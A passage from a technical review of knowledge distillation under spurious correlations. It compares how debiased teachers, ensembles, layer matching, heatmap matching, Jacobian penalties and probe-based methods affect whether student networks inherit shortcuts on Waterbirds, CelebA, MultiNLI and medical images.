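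These students did not necessarily make more errors. With the second set of teachers, the distilled student scored 64.2 per cent and the control trained on labels scored 64.0. The student made about as many mistakes as the control, but shared more of them with the teacher. Part of the asymmetry may also arise because independent models already agree on many correct answers, which leaves more room for agreement to increase on wrong ones. The control with equal probabilities scored up to 65.7 per cent, higher than the distilled student, so a gain in accuracy from soft labels need not come from anything the teacher has learned.

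The effect of temperature remains unclear. Mason-Williams and colleagues found that raising it made students less like their teachers, whereas Abbasi found teacher-specific effects at a temperature of 4 and none at 1. The results may differ because Abbasi multiplied the teacher's term in the loss by the square of the temperature, as Hinton and colleagues advise, while the formula in Mason-Williams and colleagues' paper omits this factor. Without it, raising the temperature from 1 to 4 cuts the teacher's influence on training to roughly a sixteenth.

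## Distilling from a teacher trained to avoid the shortcut

Engineers can try to remove a shortcut from the teacher before distilling, which makes it a *debiased teacher*. Its student may still learn the shortcut from the distillation data. In experiments so far, these students usually do far better than normally trained small networks on examples where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, but only about as well as small networks debiased directly.

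### Debiasing a teacher with group DRO

Several of these experiments debias the teacher with group DRO, which minimises the loss on the worst group and needs a label for the shortcut feature on every training example. Sagawa and colleagues do this by giving each group g a weight q_g that changes during training. After each example, the method updates the weight of that example's group,

q_g ← q_g · exp(η · loss)

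where η is a small step size, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. It then adjusts the network, scaling the example's effect by q_g. Suppose η is 0.01 and two groups start with equal weights but have losses of 2.0 and 0.1. After a hundred updates for each group, the first has nearly seven times the weight of the second.

The weights have little effect if the network can fit every training image, because every group's loss is then close to zero. With standard settings, group DRO raised a ResNet-50's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds only from 60.0 to 76.9 per cent, and on CelebA it scored 41.1 per cent, the same as plain training. With a strong penalty on large weights, the networks could no longer fit every training image, and group DRO reached 84.6 per cent on Waterbirds and 86.7 per cent on CelebA.

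Small groups still lost more accuracy than large ones between training and testing. On Waterbirds, accuracy fell by 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of training examples in the group. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. Worst-group accuracy rose to 90.5 per cent, while average accuracy fell from 96.6 to 93.7.

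Engineers can also use a robust objective while training the student. *Robust Distillation for Worst-class Performance* (2022) tests such an objective on the teacher, the student or both, but the objective aims to improve performance on the worst class rather than on the worst combination of class and shortcut feature.

### Why a good teacher may not be enough

Suppose a debiased teacher gives the correct bird a probability of 0.95 on every image, whatever the background. A student that looks only at the background gives 0.95 to the bird that usually appears there. On aligned images the two outputs are identical, so the student has no distillation loss. On conflicting images the teacher outputs 0.95 and 0.05 and the student outputs the reverse, so the KL divergence is

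0.95 · ln(0.95 / 0.05) + 0.05 · ln(0.05 / 0.95) = 2.65 nats

A nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms. The student's average penalty for using the shortcut depends on how many images in the transfer set conflict with it.

| Conflicting examples in the transfer set | Average penalty (nats) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 1% | 0.03 |
| 5% | 0.13 |
| 50% | 1.32 |

Without conflicting images, this student has the same loss as one that recognises birds, however good the teacher is. In *Investigating the Robustness of Subtask Distillation under Spurious Correlation* (2026), some students did little better than guessing when every training image contained the spurious cue.

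A student may also keep the shortcut and avoid the penalty by memorising the right outputs for the 240 conflicting images in Waterbirds. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with standard methods, and it classified every training image correctly, including all the waterbirds on land, but only 60.0 per cent of its worst group in the test set.

Real soft labels may carry more information than this example allows, because a teacher is more confident about some birds than others. Suppose it gives the correct class 0.95 for half the images and 0.70 for the other half, where the bird is hard to see. A student that uses only the background cannot distinguish the two halves. Its best output is 0.825 for all of them, which leaves its average loss about 0.06 nats above the minimum even if every image is aligned. The student can reduce that loss by using the bird, but it could match the teacher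 by choosing the class from the background and using the bird's visibility only to set its confidence. Varied soft labels therefore do not guarantee that it will learn to recognise birds.

### Lee and Lee's comparison

Lee and Lee tested this on four datasets. They trained teachers with group DRO and assumed that the distillation data had no shortcut labels, apart from a small validation set, as might happen if, for example, the labels are private. They distilled ResNet-50 into ResNet-18 on images, and BERT into DistilBERT on text. The text datasets were MultiNLI, where the shortcut is negation, and CivilComments, where the task is to recognise toxic comments and the shortcut is whether they mention a demographic group.

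| Worst-group accuracy (%) | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, group DRO | 90.8 | 90.7 | 78.9 | 78.8 |
| Direct student, plain training | 33.8 | 44.1 | 57.5 | 14.1 |
| Direct student, group DRO | 81.1 | 86.4 | 77.3 | 47.5 |
| Distilled, half the loss from the teacher | 67.9 | 62.0 | 69.1 | 46.2 |
| Distilled, all the loss from the teacher | 84.9 | 84.4 | 74.0 | 51.0 |
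| Teacher's last layer copied | 71.4 | 89.0 | 74.0 | 64.1 |
| Lee and Lee's full method | 87.5 | 89.5 | 75.0 | 70.2 |

Every distilled student did better on the worst group than the student with plain training. Ordinary distillation, with all the loss coming from the teacher, beat a student trained with group DRO on Waterbirds and MultiNLI but did worse on CelebA and CivilComments. This is a good result for distillation because it used no shortcut labels, while the group DRO student had them for all its training data.

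Adding the true labels to the loss made distillation less effective. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 17 points lower when half the loss came from labels than when all of it came from the teacher. A likely reason is that the label term pushes the student's probability toward 1 even after it matches the teacher's probability of, say, 0.95 on an aligned image. The student can gain that extra confidence by relying on the background.

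### Copying the last layer and upweighting the exceptions

Lee and Lee's method copies the teacher's last layer into the student and freezes it. Their reason is the earlier finding that retraining the last layer alone can remove much of a network's reliance on a shortcut. The rest of the student learns to reproduce the features that the teacher feeds into that layer, by minimising the average of

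w · ‖student's features − teacher's features‖²

The weight w is higher for images that a separate, plainly trained network gets wrong, since many of these conflict with the shortcut. Lee and Lee use the true labels only to find these errors.

ResNet-18 produces 512 features and ResNet-50 produces 2,048, so the image students need extra layers to convert one to the other. Going by Lee and Lee's description, these layers have about 2.6 million parameters, more than a fifth as many as ResNet-18. Lee and Lee gave the same layers to the other image students in the comparison. The plainly trained ResNet-18 reached 33.8 per cent on the worst group of Waterbirds with these layers, as shown in the table, and 18.6 per cent without them.

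Lee and Lee calculate that upweighting raises the effective share of conflicting images in Waterbirds from 5 to 39 per cent. Their counts imply a weight of 100, although the paper gives 50, which would still raise the share to about 34 per cent. In the invented example above, a share of 39 per cent would increase the penalty for using the background from 0.13 to about 1.04 nats.

Upweighting also helped ordinary distillation, which then reached 86.3 per cent on the worst group of Waterbirds and 89.1 on CelebA. Copying the last layer added only 1.2 and 0.4 points to these scores, less than the variation between runs, though Lee and Lee consider both parts of their method essential. Copying the layer may matter more on MultiNLI, where doing so without upweighting beat ordinary distillation by 13 points.

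### Changing the transfer set

Another experiment by Lee and Lee tests the transfer-set argument more directly. They copied the Waterbirds teacher's last layer into the student and trained the student to reproduce the teacher's features on ImageNet photographs instead of Waterbirds images, without upweighting any photographs. The table shows how much accuracy each network lost when a bird appeared on the wrong background, with the paper's swapped group names corrected, as before.

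| Accuracy lost on a conflicting background (points) | Landbirds | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 2.6 | 0.7 |
| Direct student, plain training | 40.2 | 60.6 |
| Last layer copied, Waterbirds images | 18.0 | 7.5 |
| Last layer copied, Waterbirds images with upweighting | 4.3 | 1.2 |
| Last layer copied, ImageNet images | 2.9 | 0.7 |

The student trained on ImageNet images relied on the background about as little as its teacher did. With the same teacher and method, the student trained on Waterbirds images lost 18 points on landbirds. The student therefore acquired the teacher's robustness when the transfer images did not link birds to backgrounds the way Waterbirds does. ImageNet is also far larger than Waterbirds, so some of the improvement may come from the additional data.

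Worst-group accuracy understates this success. The ImageNet student scored 82.1 per cent on its worst group, landbirds on water, compared with 87.5 for the full method. But it also got only 85.0 per cent of landbirds right on land, compared with the teacher's 93.4, so most of the shortfall came from recognising landbirds less well on either background. On CelebA, the ImageNet student scored 80.6 per cent on blond men, 8 points below the student that copied the last layer and trained on CelebA images. ImageNet images were probably less useful for learning facial features than for learning the features of birds.

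A less robust teacher gave worse results on Waterbirds. Lee and Lee replaced the group DRO teacher with one trained by *Just Train Twice*, which had a worst-group accuracy of 86.0 per cent. Its students reached 73.6 per cent with ordinary distillation and 77.0 with the full method, while a ResNet-18 trained by *Just Train Twice* without a teacher reached 80.5. The student trained with the full method classified every training image correctly, and Lee and Lee suspect that its features overfitted. This is the same problem as memorising the exceptions, which upweighting does not prevent.

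### The fall on MultiNLI

Lee and Lee argue that ordinary distillation often produces a biased student from a debiased teacher. They highlight their MultiNLI result, in which worst-group accuracy fell from 78.8 per cent for the teacher to 46.2 per cent for the student. Average accuracy also fell sharply.

| MultiNLI | Average (%) | Worst group (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 80.3 | 78.8 | 1.5 |
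| Distilled, half the loss from the teacher | 57.5 | 46.2 | 11.3 |
| Distilled, all the loss from the teacher | 57.3 | 51.0 | 6.3 |
| Direct student, plain training | 50.7 | 14.1 | 36.6 |

Average accuracy fell by 22.8 points and worst-group accuracy by 32.6, so only about 10 points of the worst group's fall are specific to it. The rest matches a general loss of ability. Distillation raised worst-group accuracy 32 points above the direct student's and cut the gap between average and worst-group accuracy by more than two thirds.

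DistilBERT can score higher on MultiNLI than Lee and Lee's students did, so its size does not explain their low averages. Du and colleagues' DistilBERT scored 82.3 per cent after ordinary training on labels. Tiwari and colleagues distilled a DistilBERT that scored 80.1 per cent on average and 78.9 on the worst group, slightly above their BERT teacher's 77.7. Something in Lee and Lee's training settings probably lowered their students' scores, so their MultiNLI results are weak evidence about whether distillation can pass on robustness.

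Tiwari and colleagues' method also takes all of its loss from the teacher and gives more weight to likely exceptions, but it finds them within the student. A small classifier attached to one of the student's earlier layers tries to predict the label. If it is right, the example keeps a weight of 1. If it is wrong, the weight is

exp(β · m^a)

where m is the difference between its two highest probabilities, and a and β are settings. With β = 4 and a = 1, a confident error with m = 0.9 gets a weight of 37, while a hesitant one with m = 0.1 gets 1.5. Confidence helps because the early classifier makes many ordinary mistakes too. After one pass through Waterbirds it misclassified nearly all the worst-group images, but only 10 to 20 per cent of its errors came from that group. Its confidence was higher on those errors than on the others.

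The method updates the weights after each pass through the data, as the student changes. On Waterbirds, its worst group was birds on their usual background, where it reached 89.8 per cent, so little of the background shortcut remained. The comparison with earlier methods is less certain. Tiwari and colleagues' table repeats Lee and Lee's results for the direct and ordinary distilled students to the decimal, so it does not independently confirm them. It also lists Lee and Lee's method at 77.9 per cent on the worst group of MultiNLI, but Lee and Lee report 70.2. The new method's advantage there is 1 point if the first figure is right and nearly 9 if the second is.

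### Teachers and students of different sizes

Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri (2025), in *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?*, compared many more teachers and students. They used five sizes each of BERT, T5 (another family of language models), ResNet and ViT, with plain training and eight debiasing methods, each applied to either text or images. For each method, they trained a teacher, a direct student and a distilled student, and tried every pairing in which the student was no larger than the teacher, running each experiment with three seeds. The challenge data were HANS for MNLI, PAWS for QQP, and the worst groups of Waterbirds and CelebA.

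The direct students in this experiment use the same debiasing method as the teacher, which makes them a stronger baseline than Lee and Lee's plainly trained students. The experiment therefore tests whether a teacher still helps when the student is already trained to avoid the shortcut.

Students did worse than their teachers on both ordinary and challenge data, and the gap generally grew with the difference in size. Cheng and colleagues conclude that robustness transfers best between models of similar size. However, a wide gap between a large teacher and a tiny student does not by itself show that distillation failed, because BERT-tiny and BERT-large already differ by more than 20 points on HANS after ordinary fine-tuning.

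Giving the same student different teachers is a better test. With a tiny student and plain training, moving from a medium to a base-sized teacher raised the reported spurious gap from 6.5 to 8.1 points. Cheng and colleagues interpret this as a more biased student. But if the gap is measured relative to the teacher, a better teacher would increase it even if the student did not change. They also find, more broadly, that a larger teacher does not reliably produce a more robust student. This fits the transfer-set argument, since a larger teacher does not add conflicting examples.

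### Distilled and direct students under the same debiasing method

On text, distilled and direct students usually scored within a point of each other on challenge data. Distilled students did better on ordinary data, so their spurious gap was wider. This wider gap is weak evidence of shortcut use, although Cheng and colleagues describe the direct students as less biased because of it. Averaged over text and images, distilled students scored 1.4 points higher than direct students on ordinary data and 0.7 points lower on challenge data, so about two thirds of the difference in the gap comes from ordinary accuracy.

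On images, direct students beat distilled ones on the worst group by about 2 points on average across the size pairings, but by 7.5 when a base-sized teacher taught a tiny student. The largest teachers did less harm than the base-sized ones, and the gap for the same tiny student was 1.9 points. The harm therefore does not grow steadily with the teacher's size, and a few poor base-sized teachers could account for much of it.

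Cheng and colleagues tried three remedies:

- **Better data.** The teacher and student both train on data with fewer spurious correlations. For text, these are artificially generated examples that researchers have filtered, and for images, they are sets with equal numbers from each group.
- **Distillation in steps.** A large model teaches the next size down, which teaches the next, until the smallest model has learned from one only slightly larger than itself.
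- **Starting from the teacher's weights.** The student begins as a copy of the teacher's first few layers, or of the whole teacher if they are the same size.

| Average difference between teacher and student (points) | Ordinary data | Challenge data | Spurious gap as printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary distillation | 5.1 | 7.3 | 12.7 |
| Better data | 2.3 | 5.4 | 8.2 |
| Distillation in steps | 3.6 | 5.9 | 9.9 |
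| Teacher's weights | 4.7 | 6.5 | 11.5 |

The figures in the last column do not fit the paper's definition of the spurious gap, which is the usual one. A student that is 5.1 points worse than its teacher on ordinary data and 7.3 points worse on challenge data has a gap 2.2 points wider than its teacher's. Averaging the absolute differences could give a higher figure, but at most 5.1 + 7.3 = 12.4. All four printed gaps exceed the sum of the other two columns by more than rounding can explain.

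The challenge column is a safer basis for comparing the remedies. There, better data reduced the difference from the teacher by 1.9 points, distillation in steps by 1.4 and using the teacher's weights by 0.8. The larger improvements reported in the paper, 4.5, 2.8 and 1.2 points, come from the gap column. Better data also did best in the comparison with direct students, where it cut the difference on challenge data from 0.7 to 0.2 points. If the transfer-set argument is right, changing the data should help most. But the teachers also trained on the new data, and these differences do not measure how accurate either model became.

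### Several debiased teachers

An *ensemble* combines the predictions of several models and is often more accurate than any one of them. Kenfack, Aïvodji and Ebrahimi Kahou (2024), in *Adaptive Group Robust Ensemble Knowledge Distillation*, tested whether a student can gain this advantage by learning from ten teachers. They gave each teacher plain training, then debiased it by retraining its last layer on part of the validation set with equal numbers of examples from each group. The students learned only from the teachers' outputs, without labels. The networks were the same as Lee and Lee's, ResNet-50 and ResNet-18 for images and BERT and DistilBERT for text.

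| Worst-group accuracy (%) | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| One debiased teacher | 90.9 | 90.1 | 77.9 |
| Direct student, plain training | 54.1 | 32.3 | 75.5 |
| Direct student, last layer retrained | 86.7 | 88.9 | 76.5 |
| Ten plainly trained teachers, averaged | 46.4 | 28.8 | 74.7 |
| Ten debiased teachers, averaged | 82.9 | 83.4 | 75.0 |
| Ten debiased teachers, adaptive weights | 87.9 | 91.9 | 75.9 |

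Retraining only the teachers' last layers raised the student's worst-group accuracy by 36 points on Waterbirds and 55 on CelebA, although the student trained on the same images. A debiased teacher's soft labels therefore carry much useful information even when the shortcut matches the label in 95 per cent of the images. On CivilComments the improvement was negligible, but plain training had left much less to correct there.

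On all three datasets, averaging ten debiased teachers was still less effective than retraining the small network's last layer. An engineer who has the group labels needed to debias the teachers this way can use those labels directly on the student. A debiased teacher is more useful when the labels are no longer available, as in the situation Lee and Lee describe.

The measured benefit of distillation also depends heavily on the baseline. Kenfack and colleagues' plainly trained ResNet-18 reached 54.1 per cent on the worst group of Waterbirds, while Lee and Lee's reached 33.8 with the extra layers and 18.6 without them. A distilled student that reached 85 per cent would beat these baselines by about 31, 51 and 66 points respectively.

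The adaptive method gives more weight to teachers that push the student away from a known biased model. For each example, it computes the direction in which training would move the student to imitate each teacher, and the direction in which it would move the student to imitate the biased model. A teacher's weight is

1 − cos(teacher's direction, biased model's direction)

The cosine is 1 when the directions are the same and −1 when they are opposite. If the cosine is 0.9 for one teacher and −0.2 for another, their weights are 0.1 and 1.2, so the second teacher supplies 92 per cent of the training signal on that example. The method needs no labels during distillation, and one debiased teacher among five was enough to improve worst-group accuracy considerably. The method can do little if every teacher uses the shortcut, because they all push the student in much the same direction as the biased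 model.

Even with adaptive weights, the student partly relearned the shortcut. In a version with five teachers, the teachers lost 1.2 points on landbirds and gained 1.2 on waterbirds when the background conflicted with the bird. The student of the averaged teachers lost 9.4 points on landbirds and 8.8 on waterbirds. Adaptive weighting reduced these losses to 6.8 and 3.9 points.

Kenfack and colleagues attribute the students' failures to their smaller capacity. With a ResNet-50 student, averaging ten debiased teachers gave 90.2 per cent accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds, almost equal to a single teacher's 90.9. A ResNet-18 reached 82.9 per cent with averaged teachers, but retraining its last layer gave 86.7, so its size explains at most part of the difference. A ResNet-50 student also shares its teachers' design and pretraining, which may make their outputs easier to reproduce.

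## Matching how the teacher decides

A student can match its teacher's answers on every transfer example but reach them differently, for instance by using the background where the teacher uses the bird. Copying the teacher's last layer, as Lee and Lee did, sets how the student weights its features but not what those features respond to. Smoothing the soft labels changes only the answers the student copies. Several newer methods also constrain what the student's answers depend on.

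### Agreement in answers and agreement in basis

Researchers measure agreement in answers with *fidelity*, the share of test examples on which student and teacher choose the same class. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that fidelity was always below 100 per cent, even when the student and teacher had the same design. *Student Capacity Moderates Knowledge Distillation Effectiveness* (2026) compared pairs of ResNets on CIFAR-10. Distillation improved accuracy mainly in the larger students, but fidelity was about the same across the pairs.

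A student with high fidelity can still rely on a shortcut. On the Waterbirds training images, a student that follows only the background agrees 95 per cent of the time with a perfect teacher that ignores it. *What Mechanisms Does Knowledge Distillation Distill?*, by Wu, Lubana and colleagues, therefore defines successful transfer by how the two models respond to changes in the input, which amounts to running the flip test on both. If changing the background changes the student's answer but not the teacher's, the two models base their answers on different features.

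### What internal layers can reveal

Each layer of a network turns an image into a list of numbers, called activations. Training the student to match the teacher's activations can penalise a shortcut even when every transfer image is aligned, because activations vary among images with the same label.

Suppose a teacher gives every flamingo a probability of 0.98, and one of its activations is 4 for flying flamingos and 2 for standing ones. If every flamingo picture carries the same mark, a student that uses only the mark can match the probability exactly. But it has to give one value for the activation, and its best choice, 3, leaves a squared error of 1 on every image. In general, the smallest squared error available to a student that uses only the shortcut s is

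E[ Var(a | s) ]

where a is the teacher's activation. This is the variation that remains among images with the same shortcut value.

The penalty does not guarantee that the student will ignore the mark. The student could use the mark to identify the class and the bird's posture to adjust the activation. It could also keep information about the mark in activations that the loss does not constrain, and use it in a later layer. The penalty's effect therefore depends on which layers and activations the method matches.

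### Five birds and a pasted digit

*Investigating the Robustness of Subtask Distillation under Spurious Correlation* (Chormai, Müller and Montavon, 2026) tested several methods on a planted shortcut. The teachers were networks trained on all 1,000 ImageNet categories, and the students had to distinguish only five of them: spoonbills, flamingos, cranes, limpkins and bustards. Chormai and colleagues pasted a handwritten digit into a top corner of some images, covering a sixteenth of the picture. The digit always matched the bird in training, with 0 for spoonbill, 1 for flamingo and so on, but was random in testing.

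They used three pairs of networks. A ResNet-18 taught a narrower ResNet-18, a large WideResNet-101 taught MobileNetV4, which is designed for phones, and a ViT-B/16 vision transformer taught EfficientFormerV2. One distillation method matched only the teacher's outputs. Four others also matched its internal layers, and one of these was SubDistill, which the group had introduced in *Distilling Lightweight Domain Experts from Large ML Models by Identifying Relevant Subspaces* (2026). The third results column gives the best of the other three.

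| Student | Images with a digit | Teacher (%) | Outputs only (%) | Best other layer method (%) | SubDistill (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow ResNet-18 | None | 98.0 | 90.8 | 92.3 | 93.6 |
| | Half | 97.6 | 83.9 | 91.6 | 91.7 |
| | All | 97.2 | 45.6 | 61.6 | 86.4 |
| MobileNetV4 | None | 98.4 | 90.0 | 91.3 | 96.8 |
| | Half | 98.0 | 62.7 | 75.1 | 92.7 |
| | All | 98.4 | 32.0 | 30.7 | 66.9 |
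| EfficientFormerV2 | None | 99.6 | 91.9 | 95.7 | 96.4 |
| | Half | 99.6 | 72.7 | 76.8 | 92.1 |
| | All | 99.6 | 24.0 | 28.5 | 58.3 |

The digits hardly affected the teachers. With a digit on every training image, the accuracy of students that matched only outputs fell to between 24.0 and 45.6 per cent, while SubDistill's students scored between 58.3 and 86.4 per cent. A student that followed the digit would be right 20 per cent of the time, because a random digit matches the bird one time in five.

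A simple calculation estimates how far each student followed the digit. Suppose it does so on a share f of test images and otherwise classifies as well as a student trained without digits:

accuracy = 20f + (1 − f) · accuracy without digits

This gives f = 0.64, 0.83 and 0.94 for the three output-only students, and 0.10, 0.39 and 0.50 for the three SubDistill students. By this estimate, SubDistill greatly reduced the shortcut but left much of it in the two students whose designs differed most from their teachers'.

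Unmarked images alone do not prevent the shortcut. MobileNetV4 scored 62.7 per cent when it matched the teacher's outputs and half the images had digits. If it still recognised 90 per cent of the unmarked birds, it got only about 35 per cent of the marked ones right. The paper reports that the other layer methods lost up to 20 points in this condition, but its table shows that one lost 28.

Chormai and colleagues also made occlusion maps to check which parts of the image the students used. They covered most patches with a uniform colour but replaced the digit with a different one, so this part of the test is also a flip test. When every training image contained a digit, students trained with outputs alone or with VID, one of the other layer methods, relied mainly on the corner with the digit. Only SubDistill's patch scores correlated positively with the teacher's.

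Two features of the experiment favour good results. First, Chormai and colleagues chose each method's loss weight and stopping point using validation images with random digits. Every method had this advantage, but an engineer who didn't know about the shortcut would not. Second, the teachers' training data had not linked pasted digits with birds. An ImageNet teacher may already have learned a natural shortcut, such as relying on the water behind a waterbird.

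### How SubDistill chooses what to match

SubDistill matches the parts of the teacher's layers that matter for the chosen task:

1. It keeps the teacher's scores for the five birds and discards the other 995.
2. At each of four layers, it records the teacher's activations a_T and how sensitive the bird scores are to them, c_T.
3. It finds a set of perpendicular directions, U, along which the product of activation and sensitivity is large on average. An activation of 10 with a sensitivity of 0 contributes nothing, while an activation of 3 with a sensitivity of 2 contributes 6.
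4. It trains the student to reproduce the teacher's activations along those directions.
5. It scales each layer's loss by the size of the teacher's activations there and adds the result to the ordinary output loss.

The loss in step 4 is

‖V(a_S − μ_S) − Uᵀ(a_T − μ_T)‖²

where a_S is the student's activations, μ_S and μ_T are averages, and V is a rotation. A rotation lets the student arrange its features differently from the teacher, but it cannot shrink an unwanted feature to hide it from the loss.

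SubDistill's advantage probably comes more from its choice of task-relevant directions than from the rotation alone. VKD, another method in the comparison, also uses orthogonal adapters, but its students fell to 57.2, 30.7 and 28.5 per cent with every image marked. The methods differ in other ways too. Matching internal layers is not enough by itself, since with MobileNetV4 and every image marked, all three other layer methods did slightly worse than matching outputs.

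### Matching explanations

*Explanation is All You Need in Distillation* (Bassi, Cavalli and Decherchi, 2024) trains the student to reproduce heatmaps of the teacher's decisions. The paper's preferred heatmap comes from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts with the score for one class and works backwards through the network, dividing each unit's relevance among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. If two inputs contribute 3 and 1 to a unit with a relevance of 8, they receive 6 and 2.

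For a teacher heatmap g_T and a student heatmap g_S, the loss is

‖g_T − g_S‖₁ / √(‖g_T‖₁ · ‖g_S‖₁)

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values. Suppose a teacher assigns 9 units of relevance to a dog and 1 to its tie, while the student assigns 1 and 9. Their answers may be identical, but this loss is 16/10 = 1.6. The penalty applies even if every training image contains the misleading tie, so the method does not need conflicting examples. Bassi and colleagues average the loss over several image resolutions. Half the time they explain the teacher's top class and half the time another class, so that the student also learns why the teacher rejects an answer.

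They tested the method on three artificial shortcuts, each present in every image of its training set. In the first, each handwritten digit had its own colour. In the second, two dog breeds wore different ties, and the teacher was CLIP. In the third, objects appeared on misleading backgrounds, and the teacher received copies of the images with the background replaced by noise. The table gives accuracy first with the cues as they were in training, then with the cues switched between classes.

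| Accuracy (%), usual cue / switched cue | Coloured digits | Dogs with ties | Objects on backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 98.6 / 98.7 | 96.0 / 96.0 | 71.4 / 71.4 |
| Plain training | 100 / 0.2 | 92.1 / 62.4 | 73.4 / 9.8 |
| Matching outputs | 100 / 87.3 | 86.1 / 75.2 | 84.7 / 52.4 |
| Matching deep features | 99.9 / 85.1 | 51.5 / 53.5 | 80.3 / 65.2 |
| Matching input gradients | 98.2 / 87.7 | 68.3 / 72.3 | 28.1 / 16.4 |
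| Matching LRP heatmaps | 99.2 / 98.3 | 79.2 / 77.2 | 73.6 / 69.2 |

Heatmap matching helps most clearly on the backgrounds. There the output-matching student beat its teacher by 13 points with the usual cue, then lost 32 points when the cues changed. An engineer who saw only the first score would have thought this student better than its teacher. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) argues more generally that a retained score should not be the default evidence of successful distillation.

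The advantage on dogs is much weaker. The accuracies are all consistent with a test set of 101 photographs. If that is the size, heatmap matching classified two more dogs correctly than output matching when the ties were switched. Matching a simpler map of where the network is active did slightly better than either, at 78.2 per cent.

Output matching did surprisingly well on coloured digits, given that no training image conflicted with the shortcut. The teacher's soft labels probably contained information about the shapes of individual digits, as in Hinton and colleagues' experiment with the missing threes. But the result was sensitive to the learning rate. Lowering it from 0.01 to 0.001 widened output matching's gap between the usual and switched colours from 12.7 to 37.5 points, while LRP's gap stayed near 1 point. An engineer without unbiased validation data could not tell which learning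 rate was safer.

Heatmap matching requires access to the teacher's weights and activations, and either a robust teacher or a way to remove the shortcut from its inputs. Removing backgrounds requires a segmentation model or hand-drawn masks. The type of heatmap also matters because some methods assume that an activation in one part of a late layer describes the same part of the image. Bassi and colleagues cite evidence that networks trained to produce such maps can learn to violate this assumption, so the map looks right while the information comes from elsewhere in the image.

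### Gradients and contrastive features

A *Jacobian* records how much each output changes when each input value changes slightly. Wu and colleagues add a penalty for differences between the student's and teacher's Jacobians to the usual distillation loss:

loss = KL divergence + ‖J_S − J_T‖²

Here J_S and J_T are the two Jacobians, and in practice the penalty has an adjustable weight. The penalty has a similar effect to matching outputs on copies of each example with a little random noise added. These copies stay very close to the original, so the noise does not turn a pasted 1 into a 0.

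High confidence can also make it hard to see that two networks rely on different features. With two classes, the sensitivity of a probability p to the input is p(1 − p) times the sensitivity of the logit. This factor is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but about 0.01 at p = 0.99. The probabilities of two confident networks can therefore have similar, nearly zero Jacobians even if only one network depends on a shortcut. Heatmaps calculated from logits avoid this problem.

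Wu and colleagues tested ResNet-18 teachers and students on images with up to three cues to the class: an ordinary photograph, a picture of clothing attached to it, and the position of a box of random pixels. They tried all 49 combinations of cues in the teacher's and student's data. Jacobian matching usually reduced the student's learning of cues that appeared only in its own data, but the researchers call the effect subtle.

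Another experiment used strings of bits whose label depended on a hard calculation, though an easier calculation sometimes gave the same answer. The teacher had learned only the hard calculation. Students learned it too, unless the easy one worked for every training example. Jacobian matching let students learn the hard calculation in fewer steps, but it still needed some examples where the easy one failed.

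Wu and colleagues' other method, contrastive distillation, compares features from the layer before the output. A small scoring function h learns to give a high value when the student's and teacher's features come from the same image and a low value when they come from different images. Training maximises

E[log h(same image)] + N · E[log(1 − h(different images))]

where N is the number of mismatched pairs for each matched one. Contrastive distillation brought the students' outputs closest to their teachers' and generally reduced use of the spurious cues, but it lowered accuracy by around 40 per cent. Wu and colleagues think longer training might remove this cost. Until it does, some of the apparent protection may come from the student learning less of everything.

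### A specialist teacher for medical images

Boland and colleagues use a teacher trained on a small set of images without the shortcut. They attach a simple classifier, called a probe, to each of the internal layers they match. The student learns from ordinary labels while its probes imitate the teacher's:

loss = cross-entropy + Σᵢ KL(student's probe i, teacher's probe i)

The sum also includes the final output. Easy shortcuts may let a network become confident in its early layers, before it has processed any signs of disease. A clean teacher is less confident in those layers, so the loss penalises the student even when every training image is aligned.

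In the main experiments, the teacher received 20 per cent of the training images and the student received the rest, with a shortcut added. The table shows results for a ResNet-18 detecting collapsed lungs, where the shortcut predicted the disease perfectly in training. Boland and colleagues measure shortcut use by the gap in detection rate between aligned and conflicting images. A gap of 1 means the network detects every case when the shortcut agrees with the disease and none when it conflicts. The last column gives AUC for the fixed-square shortcut on test images where the square was equally common in both classes.

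| | Gap, noise | Gap, fixed square | Gap, moving square | AUC, fixed square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| Labels and teacher's final output | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.42 | 0.64 |
| Labels, final output and five layers | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.75 |
| Labels and cautious probes, no teacher | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.68 |
| Trained without the shortcut | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.76 |

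Matching five internal layers as well as the final output reduced the gap far more than matching the output alone. But in the fourth row, where the method had no teacher and only pushed the student's probes towards equal probabilities for both classes, the gap shrank slightly more for noise and nearly as much for the fixed square. Much of the protection therefore seems to come from preventing early confidence. The teacher mainly helped the student recognise the disease, which raised AUC for the fixed square from 0.68 to 0.75.

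The method does not require shortcut labels for the full dataset, but someone has to assemble the clean subset. On skin images, a teacher trained on as few as 56 examples reduced the bias substantially. The shortcut was balanced between classes in the validation images for these experiments, which is another favourable condition. Boland and colleagues also tested the method on simulated brain scans, using a validation set with the same bias as the training set. It still reduced the gap significantly, though not to the level of a network trained on clean data.

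Because the teacher was usually the same size as the student, this experiment did not test compression. An engineer could deploy the teacher itself, so distillation is worthwhile only if the student does better. The comparisons with a "low-capacity" teacher used AlexNet to teach ResNet-18 and ResNet-18 to teach the deeper DenseNet-121.

### Pushing away from an early teacher

Raza, Tariq and Son (2026), in *Anti-Shortcut Distillation via Temporal Negative Knowledge Transfer*, try to identify shortcuts from the teacher's own training history. They save a copy of the teacher 15 per cent of the way through training and assume that its features contain shortcuts that the finished teacher has reduced. For each image they compute

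Δh = h_early − h_final

where h is the list of features just before the output. They then find the four directions in which Δh is largest overall and penalise the student's features when their length along these directions, as a share of the total, exceeds 0.1. A second loss pulls the student's features towards the finished teacher's and pushes them away from the early teacher's. Both are additions to ordinary labels and soft labels, and the method needs no shortcut labels.

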